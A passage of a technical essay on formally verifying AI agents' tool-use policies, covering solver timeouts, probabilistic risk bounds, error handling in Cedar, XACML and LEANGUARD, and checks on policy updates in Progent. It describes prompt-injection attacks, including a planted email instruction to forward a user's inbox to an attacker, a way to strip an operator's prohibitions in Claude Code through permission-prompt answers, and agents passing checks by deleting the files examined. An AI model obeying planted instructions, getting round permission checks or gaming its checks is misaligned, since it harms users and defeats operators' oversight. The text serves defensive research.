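- **Violated.** The original R3 is still there. A gold customer can get an unapproved refund of 150, whatever "trusted" returns.

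Google uses "three-pass taint tracking" to tell whether a suspected violation relies on such a function, but doesn't explain the three passes in its announcement. Google says the "inconclusive" result is meant to keep false alarms from stopping a software build.

An owner who gets this answer can run the real function on the customer in the suspected violation. If it returns yes, the violation is real. The owner can also give the verifier an assumption about the function, such as that it returns yes only for customers whose refunds another system caps at 100. The proof then depends on that assumption being true.

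Treating a function as uninterpreted assumes that equal inputs give equal outputs, which may not be true of a function that queries a live database. If a policy calls "trusted" on the same input in a permission and again in a prohibition, and the database changes between the calls, the two results can differ. The formula excludes that combination, so a "verified" result could be wrong. The adapter can avoid this problem by calling the function once and passing the result to the policy as a field.

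#### Nested lists and the depth limit

Google's verifier also limits how deeply it compares nested values, and users can adjust that limit. CEL lists can contain other lists, so to decide whether two unknown lists are equal, the solver has to compare their elements, then the elements of those elements, with no obvious place to stop. According to Google, "configurable-depth bounded-model checking" prevents endless loops and controls the amount of computation needed to compare nested values such as [[1], [2]].

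Bounded model checking normally searches for counterexamples only up to a chosen size. Google's announcement does not specify what the verifier returns when a value could be nested more deeply than the limit. If it returns "inconclusive", a "verified" result still covers every input. If it ignores deeper values, "verified" means only that no counterexample exists within the limit, and the checker is unsound for an action model that allows deeper values.

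A team can test whether a verifier's guarantee extends past its depth limit by setting the limit to three levels and checking a property that fails only at level five. If the verifier returns "verified", its guarantee covers only values within the limit. The team can still use such a verifier soundly if the action model forbids deeper values and the adapter rejects them.

### Running out of time

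Even a decidable query can take too long to solve, so checkers set a time limit. If the solver runs out of time, it has neither proved that the policy holds nor found a counterexample, so "inconclusive" is the only sound result. The clinical benchmark's verifier briefly treated queries that timed out as proofs, an easy mistake in code that checks only whether the solver found a counterexample.

Timeouts can also be unpredictable. Reordering the rules or upgrading the solver can turn a query that took a second into one that doesn't finish. A policy may therefore pass one day and get an inconclusive result the next, although its meaning hasn't changed.

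Splitting the query often helps. An unapproved large refund can go out only if R1, R2 or R3 permits it, so the verifier can check each rule with a separate query. If all three queries are unsatisfiable, the property holds. If only the query about R2 times out, the owner knows to simplify R2. If the policy has prohibitions, each query must include them, or the verifier might report a refund that a prohibition blocks.

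Another remedy is to run several solvers at once, because a formula that one solver cannot decide may be easy for another. Neha Rungta of AWS described in 2022 how Zelkova sends each query to several solvers and uses the first answer. This uses more computing power, and every solver has to be trustworthy, since any of them may supply the answer.

### Facts known only with some probability

A solver can prove that a policy never sends a file that a classifier has labelled as sensitive. But the classifier is sometimes wrong, so the solver can't prove that the policy never sends a sensitive file, even with more computing time.

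The usual way to use a classifier's score is to pick a cut-off and treat every score above it as a "yes". *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. An agent is about to call an outside service with text based on two messages. A classifier gives the first a 45% chance of containing confidential material and the second a 25% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, neither counts as confidential, and the call goes through. But the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%, and would be about 59% if the two were independent.

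Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the probability of a violation and block the action if the bound is too high. Their monitor checks the agent's history at run time, so its result covers one sequence of actions rather than every possible input. The result holds however the uncertain facts are correlated.

#### A worked example

In the main example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to a supplier. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The policy's rules, written in a logic language called Datalog, treat the redacted copy as sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, and the combined file as sensitive if either of its parts is.

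| | If the facts are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted copy is sensitive | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Combined file is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30 |

In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, and B is sensitive only when the redacted copy isn't. An owner who blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block the file under the worst-case calculation but release it under the calculation that assumes independence.

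The difference can be much larger. Suppose an agent runs the same redaction tool twice, and each run has a 10% failure rate. If the runs failed independently, both would fail 1% of the time. But a tool that misses an unusual account number the first time will probably miss it again, so the true rate may still be 10%.

#### Making the calculation fast enough

The exact worst case can be found by solving a linear program. The program assigns a probability to every combination of true and false facts, and maximises the total probability of the bad combinations while matching the known figures. The example has six facts and therefore 64 combinations. With 50 facts there would be about 10¹⁵, far too many for a check that has to finish before a tool call.

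The method therefore keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Pairs are enough to express the rules, because any Datalog rule can be broken into steps with at most two inputs. For 50 facts, the table has 1,326 distinct entries. A standard technique called semidefinite programming then finds the highest risk that such a table allows.

Some tables satisfy all the constraints even though no real probability distribution could produce them. The calculated risk can therefore be higher than the true worst case, but never lower. As with the intervals, the method discards some relationships between facts, so it may fail to clear a safe action.

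#### What the experiments measured

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 shell command sequences from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark and 377 agent histories from the ATBench benchmark. They compared it with Praline, an earlier tool that also gives sound bounds, with random simulation that assumes independence, and with simple cut-offs. The table gives the Intercode results when the owner tolerates a risk of 20%, 50% or 80%.

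| Method | Violations blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise bounds (the new method) | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Praline | 100% / 100% / 100% | 97.9% / 97.9% / 97.1% |
| Simulation assuming independence | 60.0% / 70.2% / 63.6% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Cut-offs | 71.6% / 70.2% / 93.9% | 98.6% / 100% / 96.9% |

A "violation" here is a case whose exact worst-case risk is above the limit, whether or not data leaked. Any method that never underestimates that risk will catch every violation, so the perfect scores in the first column are expected. The second column is more informative. The new method's bounds were tight enough to cause no unjustified blocks on Intercode. On ATBench, 98.3% of its blocks were justified at the highest risk limit and 100% at the other two. The researchers generated the classifier and redaction error rates at random, and they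 left out cases with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation would have taken too long.

Much of the gap in simulation's original results came from the choice of values. The classifier scores came as ranges, and the simulation drew values from anywhere within them, which lowers its estimate of the risk. When the researchers used the top of each range in a later experiment, simulation blocked 95.8%, 83.0% and 93.9% of the Intercode violations, though independence still caused misses.

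Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. When two files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 36% if they are independent, but only 20% if they are always sensitive together. When the researchers specified that all the input files were positively correlated and the redactions independent, only 60.6% of the simulation's blocks were justified at the strictest limit, compared with 98.2% for the new method.

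On average, the new method took 221 milliseconds per Intercode case and 303 per ATBench case, while Praline took 1,015 and 7,227. Praline was faster on a third set of tasks, on leaks in cryptographic software, where it took 330 milliseconds and the new method took 1,927. Every solver-based method had a 15-second limit. Praline reached the limit on several tasks and fell back on looser bounds, which were still sound but blocked some safe actions.

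#### Where the bounds stop being useful

Long histories are the main difficulty. Suppose an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive. If nothing is known about their correlations, the worst-case risk is 50 × 2%, or 100%, and the monitor will block the result at any limit. If the files were independent, the risk would be about 64%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that any method that assumes nothing about correlation has this problem, so the owner has to supply knowledge of how the errors are related.

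The bound also depends on the error rates used to calculate it. The researchers suggest measuring a tool on examples with known answers and calculating a confidence limit. For example, a tool with no failures in 100 trials has a failure rate below about 3%, at 95% confidence. That figure can still be wrong, and it applies only if real use resembles the trials. The method also assumes attackers can't affect the error rates. This is a strong assumption for a classifier that reads text from strangers, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until the classifier misses it.

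Another way to handle uncertain input is to decline to answer, as AWS's Automated Reasoning checks do. These checks compare a language model's written answers with formal rules, so they must first translate the text into logic. According to Buliani and colleagues, several language models translate it in parallel, and if they disagree, the service returns "ambiguous" with two possible readings. On a question-answering dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, more than 99% of the answers that the service marked as valid were valid. The solver's proof depends on the translation being right, and agreement between language models is only evidence of that.

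### When the solver itself is wrong

In all the cases so far, a sound checker can report that it has no answer. A bug in the solver is more dangerous, because the checker may report a proof that doesn't exist. Torlak's theorems about Cedar assume a correct solver, and Google's verifier likewise relies on Z3.

Researchers look for such bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. They need formulas whose right answers they already know. In 2020, Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su found a way to make them by fusing pairs of existing formulas. For example, "x > 3" and "y < 2" can both be true. Now introduce a new number z, equal to x + y, and replace x in the first formula with z − y:

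> z − y > 3 and y < 2 and z = x + y

The values x = 4, y = 1 and z = 5 satisfy all three conditions, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" has a bug. The same method works on formulas too long and complicated for anyone to easily tell the right answer by looking.

Four months of fuzzing uncovered 45 confirmed bugs in the arithmetic and string reasoning of Z3 and CVC4. Cedar's analyses use CVC4's successor, cvc5. Of the 45 bugs, 29 were soundness bugs, a term that here covers both wrong "satisfiable" and wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. Only a wrong "unsatisfiable" can produce a false proof. These results show that widely used solvers can give wrong answers about numbers and text, which most tool policies contain. They don't show how often a policy check would go wrong, because the developers soon fixed most of the bugs and fuzzing produces stranger formulas than policies do.

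Comparing two versions of a checker won't necessarily catch a wrong answer from the solver. AWS compares its Lean and Rust analyses every day, but if both send equivalent formulas to the same solver, they may get the same wrong answer. Using two independent solvers is safer, though both could still be wrong in the same way.

A stronger remedy is to make the solver justify each "unsatisfiable" with a proof certificate, a list of small steps that ends in a contradiction. A separate program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. This program can be much shorter and simpler than the solver because it doesn't have to search for the proof. If a bug makes the solver wrongly answer "unsatisfiable", the certificate will contain a step that doesn't follow, and the checker will reject it. The correctness of the result then depends on the certificate checker and the translation of the policy,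 but not on the solver.

For the repaired refund policy, the certificate would follow the same rule-by-rule argument as before. Lean can already check certificates for formulas over bit-vectors. It translates the formula into one with only yes/no variables, sends it to an outside solver, and checks the solver's certificate with a program that Lean's developers have proved correct. Cedar's formulas also contain strings, sets and uninterpreted functions. The solver cvc5 can produce proofs for many such formulas, but support varies between theories, and if a proof step lacks a detailed justification, users have to trust the solver for that step.

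Certificates take time to produce and can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a mathematical problem about colouring whole numbers with a certificate of about 200 terabytes. A policy query that a solver settles in a few milliseconds would normally need a certificate only a tiny fraction of that size.

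## Verdict functions that answer every input

A proof that no bad refund gets through assumes that the policy engine returns a verdict on every input. Suppose the adapter can't find the order, so the price field is empty. All three refund rules compare the amount with the price, so the engine can't evaluate any of them. The system still has to run the refund or block it. If the policy's author didn't specify which, the outcome depends on the exception handler.

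### What makes an evaluator partial

A total verdict function returns exactly one verdict for every modelled action, including malformed and unforeseen ones. An evaluator that fails to do so for even one action is partial. Partiality has five common causes, and each needs its own rule.

| Cause | Refund example | Rule that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matches | a refund of 50 on an order of 40 | a default, such as deny |
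| Rules conflict | a permission and a prohibition both cover the same refund | a precedence rule, such as "prohibitions win" |
| A field is missing | the order lookup returned no price | a check that rejects incomplete actions, or a test for the field inside the rule |
| Evaluation fails | amount + fee is too large for 64 bits | an error rule, such as "skip the rule" or "deny the action" |
| Evaluation doesn't finish | a rule waits for a fraud-detection service that is down | a time limit with a fixed verdict |

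The last row needs a rule outside the evaluator, because a program that hangs can't report its own timeout. The host has to time the evaluation and treat a missing answer as a verdict. Cedar mostly avoids this problem because its language has no loops. Its security guide still advises services to limit input size, because very large inputs can exhaust memory.

### Finding gaps and conflicts

XACML, an older standard language for access rules that the standards body OASIS maintains, names the incomplete cases. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (OASIS, 2017) defines four decisions: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate. "Not applicable" means that no rule covers the request. "Indeterminate" means that evaluation failed, for instance because the engine couldn't retrieve an attribute. OASIS's draft of version 4.0 keeps the same four decisions.

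When several rules apply, a combining algorithm merges their results. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson wrote a formal semantics for XACML because its English definitions could be misread. They list four standard algorithms: permit-overrides, deny-overrides, first-applicable and only-one-applicable. The first three resolve conflicts, but only-one-applicable returns "indeterminate" if two policies apply, so the conflict must be resolved elsewhere.

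Merging is harder when a rule fails to evaluate. Under deny-overrides, if a prohibition holds and a permission fails to evaluate, the answer is "deny" whatever the permission would have returned. If the permission holds and the prohibition fails to evaluate, the right answer could be "permit" or "deny". XACML 3.0 therefore records which results a failed rule could have produced. As a reply in the mailing-list thread *Some Doubts On Indeterminate Result With 3.0* explains, this detail stays inside the decision engine, and the program that enforces the decision receives only "indeterminate".

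An XACML engine can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, but the program that enforces its decision can only run the action or block it. The standard describes a deny-biased version of this program, which runs only what the engine permits, and a permit-biased version, which blocks only what the engine denies. It also describes a basic version, whose behaviour on NotApplicable and Indeterminate is undefined. A system that uses the basic version is therefore partial, even if its engine answers every request.

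Belnap's four-valued logic can be used to find the problem cases before deployment. The philosopher Nuel Belnap designed it in 1977 for computers that receive information from several sources. Its values are true, false, neither and both. Glenn Bruns and Michael Huth applied it to access control in 2008. For each action, one checks whether any permission covers it and, separately, whether any prohibition does.

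| | No prohibition applies | A prohibition applies |
|---|---|---|
| A permission applies | allow | conflict ("both") |
| No permission applies | gap ("neither") | deny |

Both problem cases translate directly into solver queries. Take the original refund policy, with the faulty R3 for gold customers, and add a prohibition:

> F1: forbid if amount > 100 and not approved

The solutions to the conflict query are the actions that F1 and at least one permission both cover. These are exactly the unapproved refunds above 100 that R3 wrongly permits. The solutions to the gap query are the actions that no rule covers, such as a refund of 50 on an order of 40.

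The gap and the conflict can each become "allow" or "deny", so there are four ways to turn the table into a two-verdict function. Cedar denies in both cases. It is better to run the queries before this conversion, because afterwards gaps and conflicts look like any other denial, and the author loses a clue that two rules disagree.

### Defaults that allow

A total policy returns a verdict for every input, but the verdict may not be sensible. For example, a policy that allows everything is total, and so is one that denies everything. The repaired refund policy still allows a refund of −50 on any ordinary order, because −50 is below both 100 and the price. Depending on the payment tool, that might charge the customer. The proof about large refunds doesn't rule this out, because it covers only amounts above 100.

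Some agent frameworks allow any action that no rule matches. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) describes SEAgent, which records how information flows between agents and tools and compares each new call with a list of policies. It tries the most specific policies first and applies the first that matches. If none matches, the call runs. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a tool that screens shell commands, web requests and file operations against 170 rules, and it also allows unmatched actions by default. An owner can change the default, but five of the tool's regression tests check that harmless commands such as "git status" pass without matching any rule.

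The reasoning is that a coding agent issues thousands of harmless commands that nobody could list in advance, while the dangerous ones seem easier to list. SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks its developers used. But under this default, any danger missing from the list gets through. Yang reports the right verdict on 96.7% of 630 test commands, and on about 93% of those disguised by shell tricks, after adding rules for some commands the tool had missed. If the tool can't undo a disguise, the command may match no rule and run.

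AgentTrust handles errors more cautiously than gaps. If the tool crashes or can't reach the language model it uses for doubtful cases, it returns "review", and the command doesn't run.

### When a prohibition fails in Cedar

Cedar has the opposite combination. It blocks actions that no rule matches but skips any rule that fails to evaluate. Skipping a failed permission is cautious because it removes a reason to allow the action, but skipping a failed prohibition can let through an action that the rule would have blocked.

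In an example from the blog One Cloud Please, one rule permits everything, and a second forbids everything unless the field viaAdminNetwork is true. The schema makes that field optional. If a request omits it, evaluating the second rule causes an error. Cedar then skips that rule and allows the request, because only the rule permitting everything remains.

One remedy is to always supply the field. Another is to test for it inside the rule, though the direction of the test matters:

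> forbid unless (viaAdminNetwork is present and true)
>
> forbid when (viaAdminNetwork is present and false)

Neither version can raise an error on a missing field. If the field is absent, the first rule forbids the request, but the second doesn't apply, so the request is again allowed. Besides ruling out errors, the owner therefore has to check the property itself, by querying for an allowed request that lacks a confirmed admin network.

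Cedar's documentation explains that the designers considered denying every request on which any rule fails. They rejected this because an application that had worked well with 100 rules could suddenly deny everything after someone added a faulty 101st. A comment in Cedar's source code notes that the team debated other modes, but skipping failed rules is the only one available. Cedar's response lists the rules that failed, so an application can make a stricter decision.

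A stricter option is to treat a failed prohibition as satisfied but still skip failed permissions. The part of a Cedar rule that names the user, action and resource can never fail, so a faulty prohibition would block only the requests it names. A prohibition that names no specific user, like the one about the admin network, would still block everyone. Cerbos, which makes a competing engine, added a strict mode in version 0.55.0 that turns errors in conditions into denials.

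Cedar's main answer is to exclude errors before deployment. Its type checker rejects a rule that compares text with a number, or that reads an optional field without testing for it. Addition can still overflow, and the never-errors analysis covers that case. Suppose the owner replaces F1 with a prohibition that counts the fee:

> forbid if amount + fee > 100 and not approved

The analysis asks the solver for an input on which this rule fails, and it might return the largest 64-bit amount with a fee of 1. If the order cost as much and the customer were gold, the original R3 would then permit the refund. No real order costs that much, but an attacker may control other fields in other tools. The author can guard the addition:

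> forbid if (amount < 0 or fee < 0 or amount > 100 or fee > 100 or amount + fee > 100) and not approved

Cedar stops evaluating an "or" at the first true condition, so it now adds only numbers between 0 and 100. For amounts and fees of zero or more, the rule means the same as before. It also blocks the unapproved refund of −50.

Cedar's theorems about this analysis cover only well-formed inputs that fit the schema. Any other input can still cause an error, so the application has to reject it before evaluation.

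### LEANGUARD makes errors block the action

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, chose the other error rule. Their system checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean before the call runs. A policy has permits, requirements and forbids. A permit marks an action as belonging to an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition such as the customer's confirmation, and a forbid blocks the action outright. The decision context c contains the call, the relevant facts and the history of earlier events. With p, r and f for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to c, the admission formula is:

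> allow ⇔ (p₁(c) or p₂(c) or …) and (r₁(c) and r₂(c) and …) and (not f₁(c) and not f₂(c) and …) and ErrorFree(c)

The first bracket makes denial the default, because an empty "or" is false. The last term, ErrorFree, requires every relevant part of the policy to evaluate without error. This matters most for the forbids, which appear negated. If an evaluator treated a forbid that produced an error as false, "not f" would be true, and missing evidence would help to authorise the call. With ErrorFree in the formula, LEANGUARD would deny the request that lacks viaAdminNetwork.

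The soundness theorem states that whenever LEANGUARD returns "allow", the context satisfies this formula as interpreted in LeanLTL, a separately defined logic of events over time. The underlying proofs also cover the converse, so the program and the formula agree on every history. "Sound" here describes the evaluator, so the theorem holds even if a rule is mistaken. The guarantee also requires the adapter to report the facts accurately and every consequential call to pass through the check.

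Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated retail, airline and telecom customers. DTap measures resistance to prompt injection, both in the user's request (direct) and in material the agent reads (indirect). When LEANGUARD denies a call, one version reports only that the call didn't run, while the other also names the rule that failed and gives a hint.

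| | No guard | LEANGUARD | LEANGUARD with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | not tested | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | not tested | 12.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the system runs only what the policy admits. The 33 is more informative because it shows that forbidden calls were fairly rare to begin with. They occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, which is a lower bound because consent couldn't be checked afterwards. Preventing them lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points. With feedback, the drop was 1.8 points, which is not statistically significant. That drop came from retail, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while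 airline and telecom improved slightly.

Strict error handling explains little of the collapse in completion of harmless DTap tasks. The agents had permission to read but not to write, so they couldn't book a trip or place a trade. Of the 1,918 harmless cases that agents completed only without the guard, 103 first ran into an error check, and about half of those 103 were medical cases in which the policy blocked patient registration. In telecom, where few tasks need writes, completion barely changed (75.1% without the guard and 75.3% with it), while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. These percentages exclude episodes that the benchmark failed to score, of which there were 1,832 with the guard and 1,336 without it.

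LEANGUARD also denies calls whose effects it can't determine. It stopped 5,792 such calls on DTap, nearly half of them general shell commands. AgentTrust would let an unrecognised command run.

An agent can continue a task after a denial. On τ²-bench, feedback cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less. Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for small changes that would make denied calls acceptable. Of 252 denials caused by the values in a call, the search repaired 88, each with a proof that the policy admits the new version. Most of these repairs would have sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the experiments, so no agent received a repaired call.

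### Why denying when undecided is safe, and when it isn't

Blocking an action whenever the checker can't decide preserves any guarantee that no forbidden action runs. Suppose a checker returns "allow", "deny" or "inconclusive" for each action, and never returns "allow" for a forbidden one. The host runs an action only on "allow", so it treats "inconclusive" the same as "deny".

An action runs only if the checker returns "allow" for it. The checker never returns "allow" for an action in B, so no action in B ever runs.

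The proof doesn't depend on how often the checker is undecided or why. The same reasoning covers every property of the form "if an action runs, then some condition holds", including the refund property, because an extra denial only removes cases in which the condition has to hold. Every proof of this kind therefore remains valid if an application denies some of the actions that Cedar allows.

The same approach works for whole policies. If Google's verifier for CEL returns "inconclusive" on a new policy, the owner can withhold the new permissions until someone settles the question.

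The argument fails when doing nothing causes harm. Suppose an agent can revoke access keys, and its owner requires that it always be able to revoke stolen ones. If the checker can't decide whether a revocation is allowed and the host denies the call, the stolen key still works. Denial can also break a rule about the state of the world. An agent might transfer money with one call that withdraws it and another that deposits it. If the host allows the withdrawal and then denies the deposit, the money is missing from both accounts, although no forbidden action ran.

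Let M be the set of actions that must be allowed, B the set that must be denied, and U the set on which the checker is undecided. Denying everything in U is safe only if U and M don't overlap, and allowing everything in U is safe only if U and B don't overlap. If U overlaps with both, no single default works, but the owner can often choose a default for each tool, such as denying undecided refunds and allowing undecided key revocations. A solver can check the resulting policy by searching for a stolen key whose revocation the policy doesn't allow.

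Under this default for revocations, an attacker who can make the checker fail could revoke valid keys. The owner has to judge which mistake is easier to undo. A wrongly revoked key is usually easy to reissue, but stolen data can't be recovered.

### How often a system reaches a real decision

A system can return a verdict every time and still rarely judge the action. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured this in a simulated bank, where a gate had to decide whether the evidence justified an action before an agent could change any data. The gates were AI models rather than formal policies, and they could answer "allow", "block" or "review", where "review" meant that required evidence was missing.

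In one version, a language model served as the gate, and 644 of its 656 answers (98.2%) were valid. But agents had proposed 916 eligible actions, so only 70.3% of them received a valid decision. A size check stopped 259 actions before they reached the gate because the accumulated documents and dialogue exceeded 90,000 bytes, and one more got no response. For a second gate, which returned a category with probabilities, the two figures were 99.5% and 73.8%.

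The system as a whole answered every time because it treated an oversized input as "review" and withheld the action. This protects the bank in the way the proof describes, but the verdict has little to do with the evidence. An agent could propose again after a denial, but a third denial ended the attempt. With the language-model gate, 71 attempts ended this way, and the size check caused all three denials in 67 of them. Shortening the documents might have helped those agents more than a better model would.

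Agents with only basic structural checks completed 121 of 270 scheduled tasks, compared with 81 with the language-model gate and 70 with the other gate. Some outcomes are unknown, but the order stays the same however they turned out. Khatchadourian cautions that the gap doesn't show which system acted more safely, because a gate may lower completion by stopping bad actions as well as good ones.

### A separate verdict for "cannot judge"

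A judge that has the option to abstain may not use it properly. Khatchadourian also tested both gates on constructed cases with known answers. When required evidence was missing, the right answer was "review". The language model answered "review" in 56 of 107 such cases, and the other gate did so in 2 of 108. The other gate allowed the action in 36 of those 108 cases, and it also blocked 40 of 107 actions that the rules permitted. It was highly consistent, but in 46 cases it gave the same wrong answer on all three tries.

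A separate verdict is worth having if someone will respond to it differently. A customer can do something about a refund that lacks approval, but not about a fraud-detection service that is down. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies this distinction in programs that check an agent's finished work. If a file won't parse, either the agent wrote it badly or the checker's own files are damaged, and the error message can be the same in both cases. In the paper's solution, the operator declares before each run which files the agent may not change. A fault in one of those files points to the checker, and a fault in any other file counts against the agent.

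They also insist that "nothing to check" must be treated as a result about the work. Otherwise an agent can pass a test by deleting the file it examines. They found 47 checks with this kind of flaw in shipped code. Policies can have the same flaw. The rule "every recipient is an employee" is true of a message with no recipients, so the policy needs to require at least one recipient if the mail tool might fill in a default address.

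A verdict function can attach the extra information to "allow" or "deny" instead of returning a third verdict. Cerbos' *Not every authorization decision is allow or deny* describes a refund rule that denies the request and attaches a note that a manager can approve it. The note never changes the decision, so a program that ignores it still blocks the refund. This is easier to verify than a third verdict, because every property can still refer to only "allow" and "deny". LEANGUARD similarly uses two verdicts and records which rules failed and which ended in an error.

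Asking a person is the clearest case for a third verdict, but the verdict function can't return a final verdict until the person answers. SEAgent can return "ask", and its prompt offers "disallow" as the default. An unattended agent also needs a deadline after which the system applies that default. An attacker who can cause errors at will could send a reviewer hundreds of requests and hope for one careless approval. Errors that only an engineer can fix should therefore lead to a denial and an alert to the engineer.

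## Checking that a policy change grants nothing new

Owners keep editing a policy after they have verified it. They could prove every property again after each edit, but they may never have written down all the properties that matter. Comparing the new policy with the old one requires no list of properties. The solver looks for an action that satisfies:

> the new policy allows it and the old policy denies it

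If the new policy permits no action that the old one denies, the change is a narrowing. If the solver finds such an action, the owner has a concrete example of the added permission. Cedar's "implies" analysis performs the same check, with the new policy as C and the old one as D.

The repair of the refund policy added "and (amount ≤ 100 or approved)" to R3 and left R1 and R2 unchanged. Because the repair only added a condition, any refund that meets the new R3 also meets the original. The new policy therefore allows no refund that the old one didn't, and the query is unsatisfiable. Undoing the repair would swap the two policies in the query and make it satisfiable, and the solver might return the unapproved refund of 101 to a gold customer as a counterexample.

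The text of an edit doesn't show whether the policy now permits more or less. Adding the rule "allow if approved, gold and amount ≤ price" grants nothing new, because R2 already allows those refunds. Deleting the prohibition F1 while the faulty R3 remains makes the policy shorter but allows large unapproved refunds.

A narrowing only adds denials, so it can't break a rule about what must not run, even an unwritten one. It can still break a requirement that something be allowed, since deleting all three refund rules is also a narrowing.

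### Policies that change while the agent works

An agent often can't tell at the start of a task which tools it will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver determines which updates need approval.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack, but one recent message contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

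| Proposed update | Solver's result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permit reading mail, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | expansion | waits for approval |
| Permit Slack messages only to the user's own handle | narrowing | applies at once |
| Permit sending mail (if the planted instruction fools the model) | expansion | waits for approval, which the approver can refuse |

Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when certain conditions on its arguments hold. A condition can compare an argument with a constant, look inside a list, check the list's length or match text against a regular expression, and "and", "or" and "not" can join several conditions. A rule also has a fallback for blocked calls, which can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. Progent checks the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule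 matches. For one tool, this gives the formula:

> permitted = no forbid rule matches and at least one allow rule matches

For each tool, Progent uses Z3 to check whether any arguments make the new formula true and the old one false. If any do, the update counts as an expansion, even if it also removes many permissions. Switching the permitted Slack recipient from one person to another therefore needs approval.

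As a result, the set of calls the agent may make never grows between approvals, a guarantee Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement". It holds even if an attacker has completely misled the model that writes the updates, provided that Z3 and the translation into formulas are correct. The translation matters because Progent enforces its rules with a JSON Schema library but uses Z3 to compare them. In JSON Schema, the pattern "alice" matches any text that contains those letters in sequence, including "malice". If the formula treated the pattern as an exact match, Z3 could classify a change that allowed new recipients as a narrowing. Torlak's proofs rule out this kind of mismatch for Cedar. Shi and colleagues don't say what Progent does if Z3 returns "unknown". Treating that result as an expansion would preserve the guarantee.

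Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions in banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and on ASB, which has ten agent scenarios. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was both the agent and the policy writer. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 70.3% of those on ASB succeeded. With it, the rates fell to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

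We can learn little about the solver's check from these figures, because the approver in these tests accepted every expansion. They mostly reflect how well the language model wrote policies. On AgentDojo, a first policy that never changed already cut successful attacks to 2.5%. Accepting every expansion gave a rate of 1.0% and refusing every expansion gave a slightly lower one, so refusing expansions prevented at most one attack in a hundred on this benchmark. Careful human review of the first policy and every expansion brought the rate to zero. The check matters more against an attacker who can reliably fool the policy writer, which the three adaptive attacks in the paper rarely did.

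Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human approver would have had few requests to read. The setup permitted non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, which may have kept the share of expansions down. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users can approve the wrong request.

### Updates from other parties

Many coding agents let a plugin or a remote service answer permission prompts, and an answer can include a rule change, such as "always allow this command". *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) showed that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a party trusted only to answer prompts could use an answer to delete one of the operator's prohibitions.

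Fei and colleagues then proved which updates such a system can safely accept. If it doesn't record who wrote each rule, it must refuse any update that would permit something the current policy denies. The current policy may be exactly what the operator wrote, in which case the update would permit something the operator had denied. Progent's check for narrowing meets this condition, so they class it as safe, based on its design rather than on test runs. A system that records who wrote each rule can accept more updates, because it can let each party delete its own rules.

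The comparison has to include every program that reads the policy. Claude Code's sandbox, which limits the files and hosts that commands can reach, takes its limits from the same rules as the permission check. A new permission for a host can't override a prohibition in the permission check, but it does let sandboxed commands reach that host. A filter that refused only deletions and replacements of prohibitions allowed one of the operator's sandbox restrictions to be lost in more than a third of 20,000 simulated runs.

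The formula must also combine rules the same way the engine does. In some agents the last matching rule wins, so a saved "always allow" can override an older prohibition. Fei and colleagues proved that saving such an answer is safe only if the new rule ranks no higher than any prohibition or covers only the call in question. An exhaustive search of 12,096 small combinations found lost restrictions in exactly the 8,946 that are unsafe under the theorem.

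### When two rules together cover a third

Deleting a prohibition is harmless if the remaining prohibitions still cover everything it denied. Suppose a policy forbids an agent to open records 0 to 100, and two other rules forbid records 0 to 50 and records 51 to 100. An update deletes the first rule. The exact query looks for a record that would become accessible:

> 0 ≤ n ≤ 100 and not (0 ≤ n ≤ 50) and not (51 ≤ n ≤ 100)

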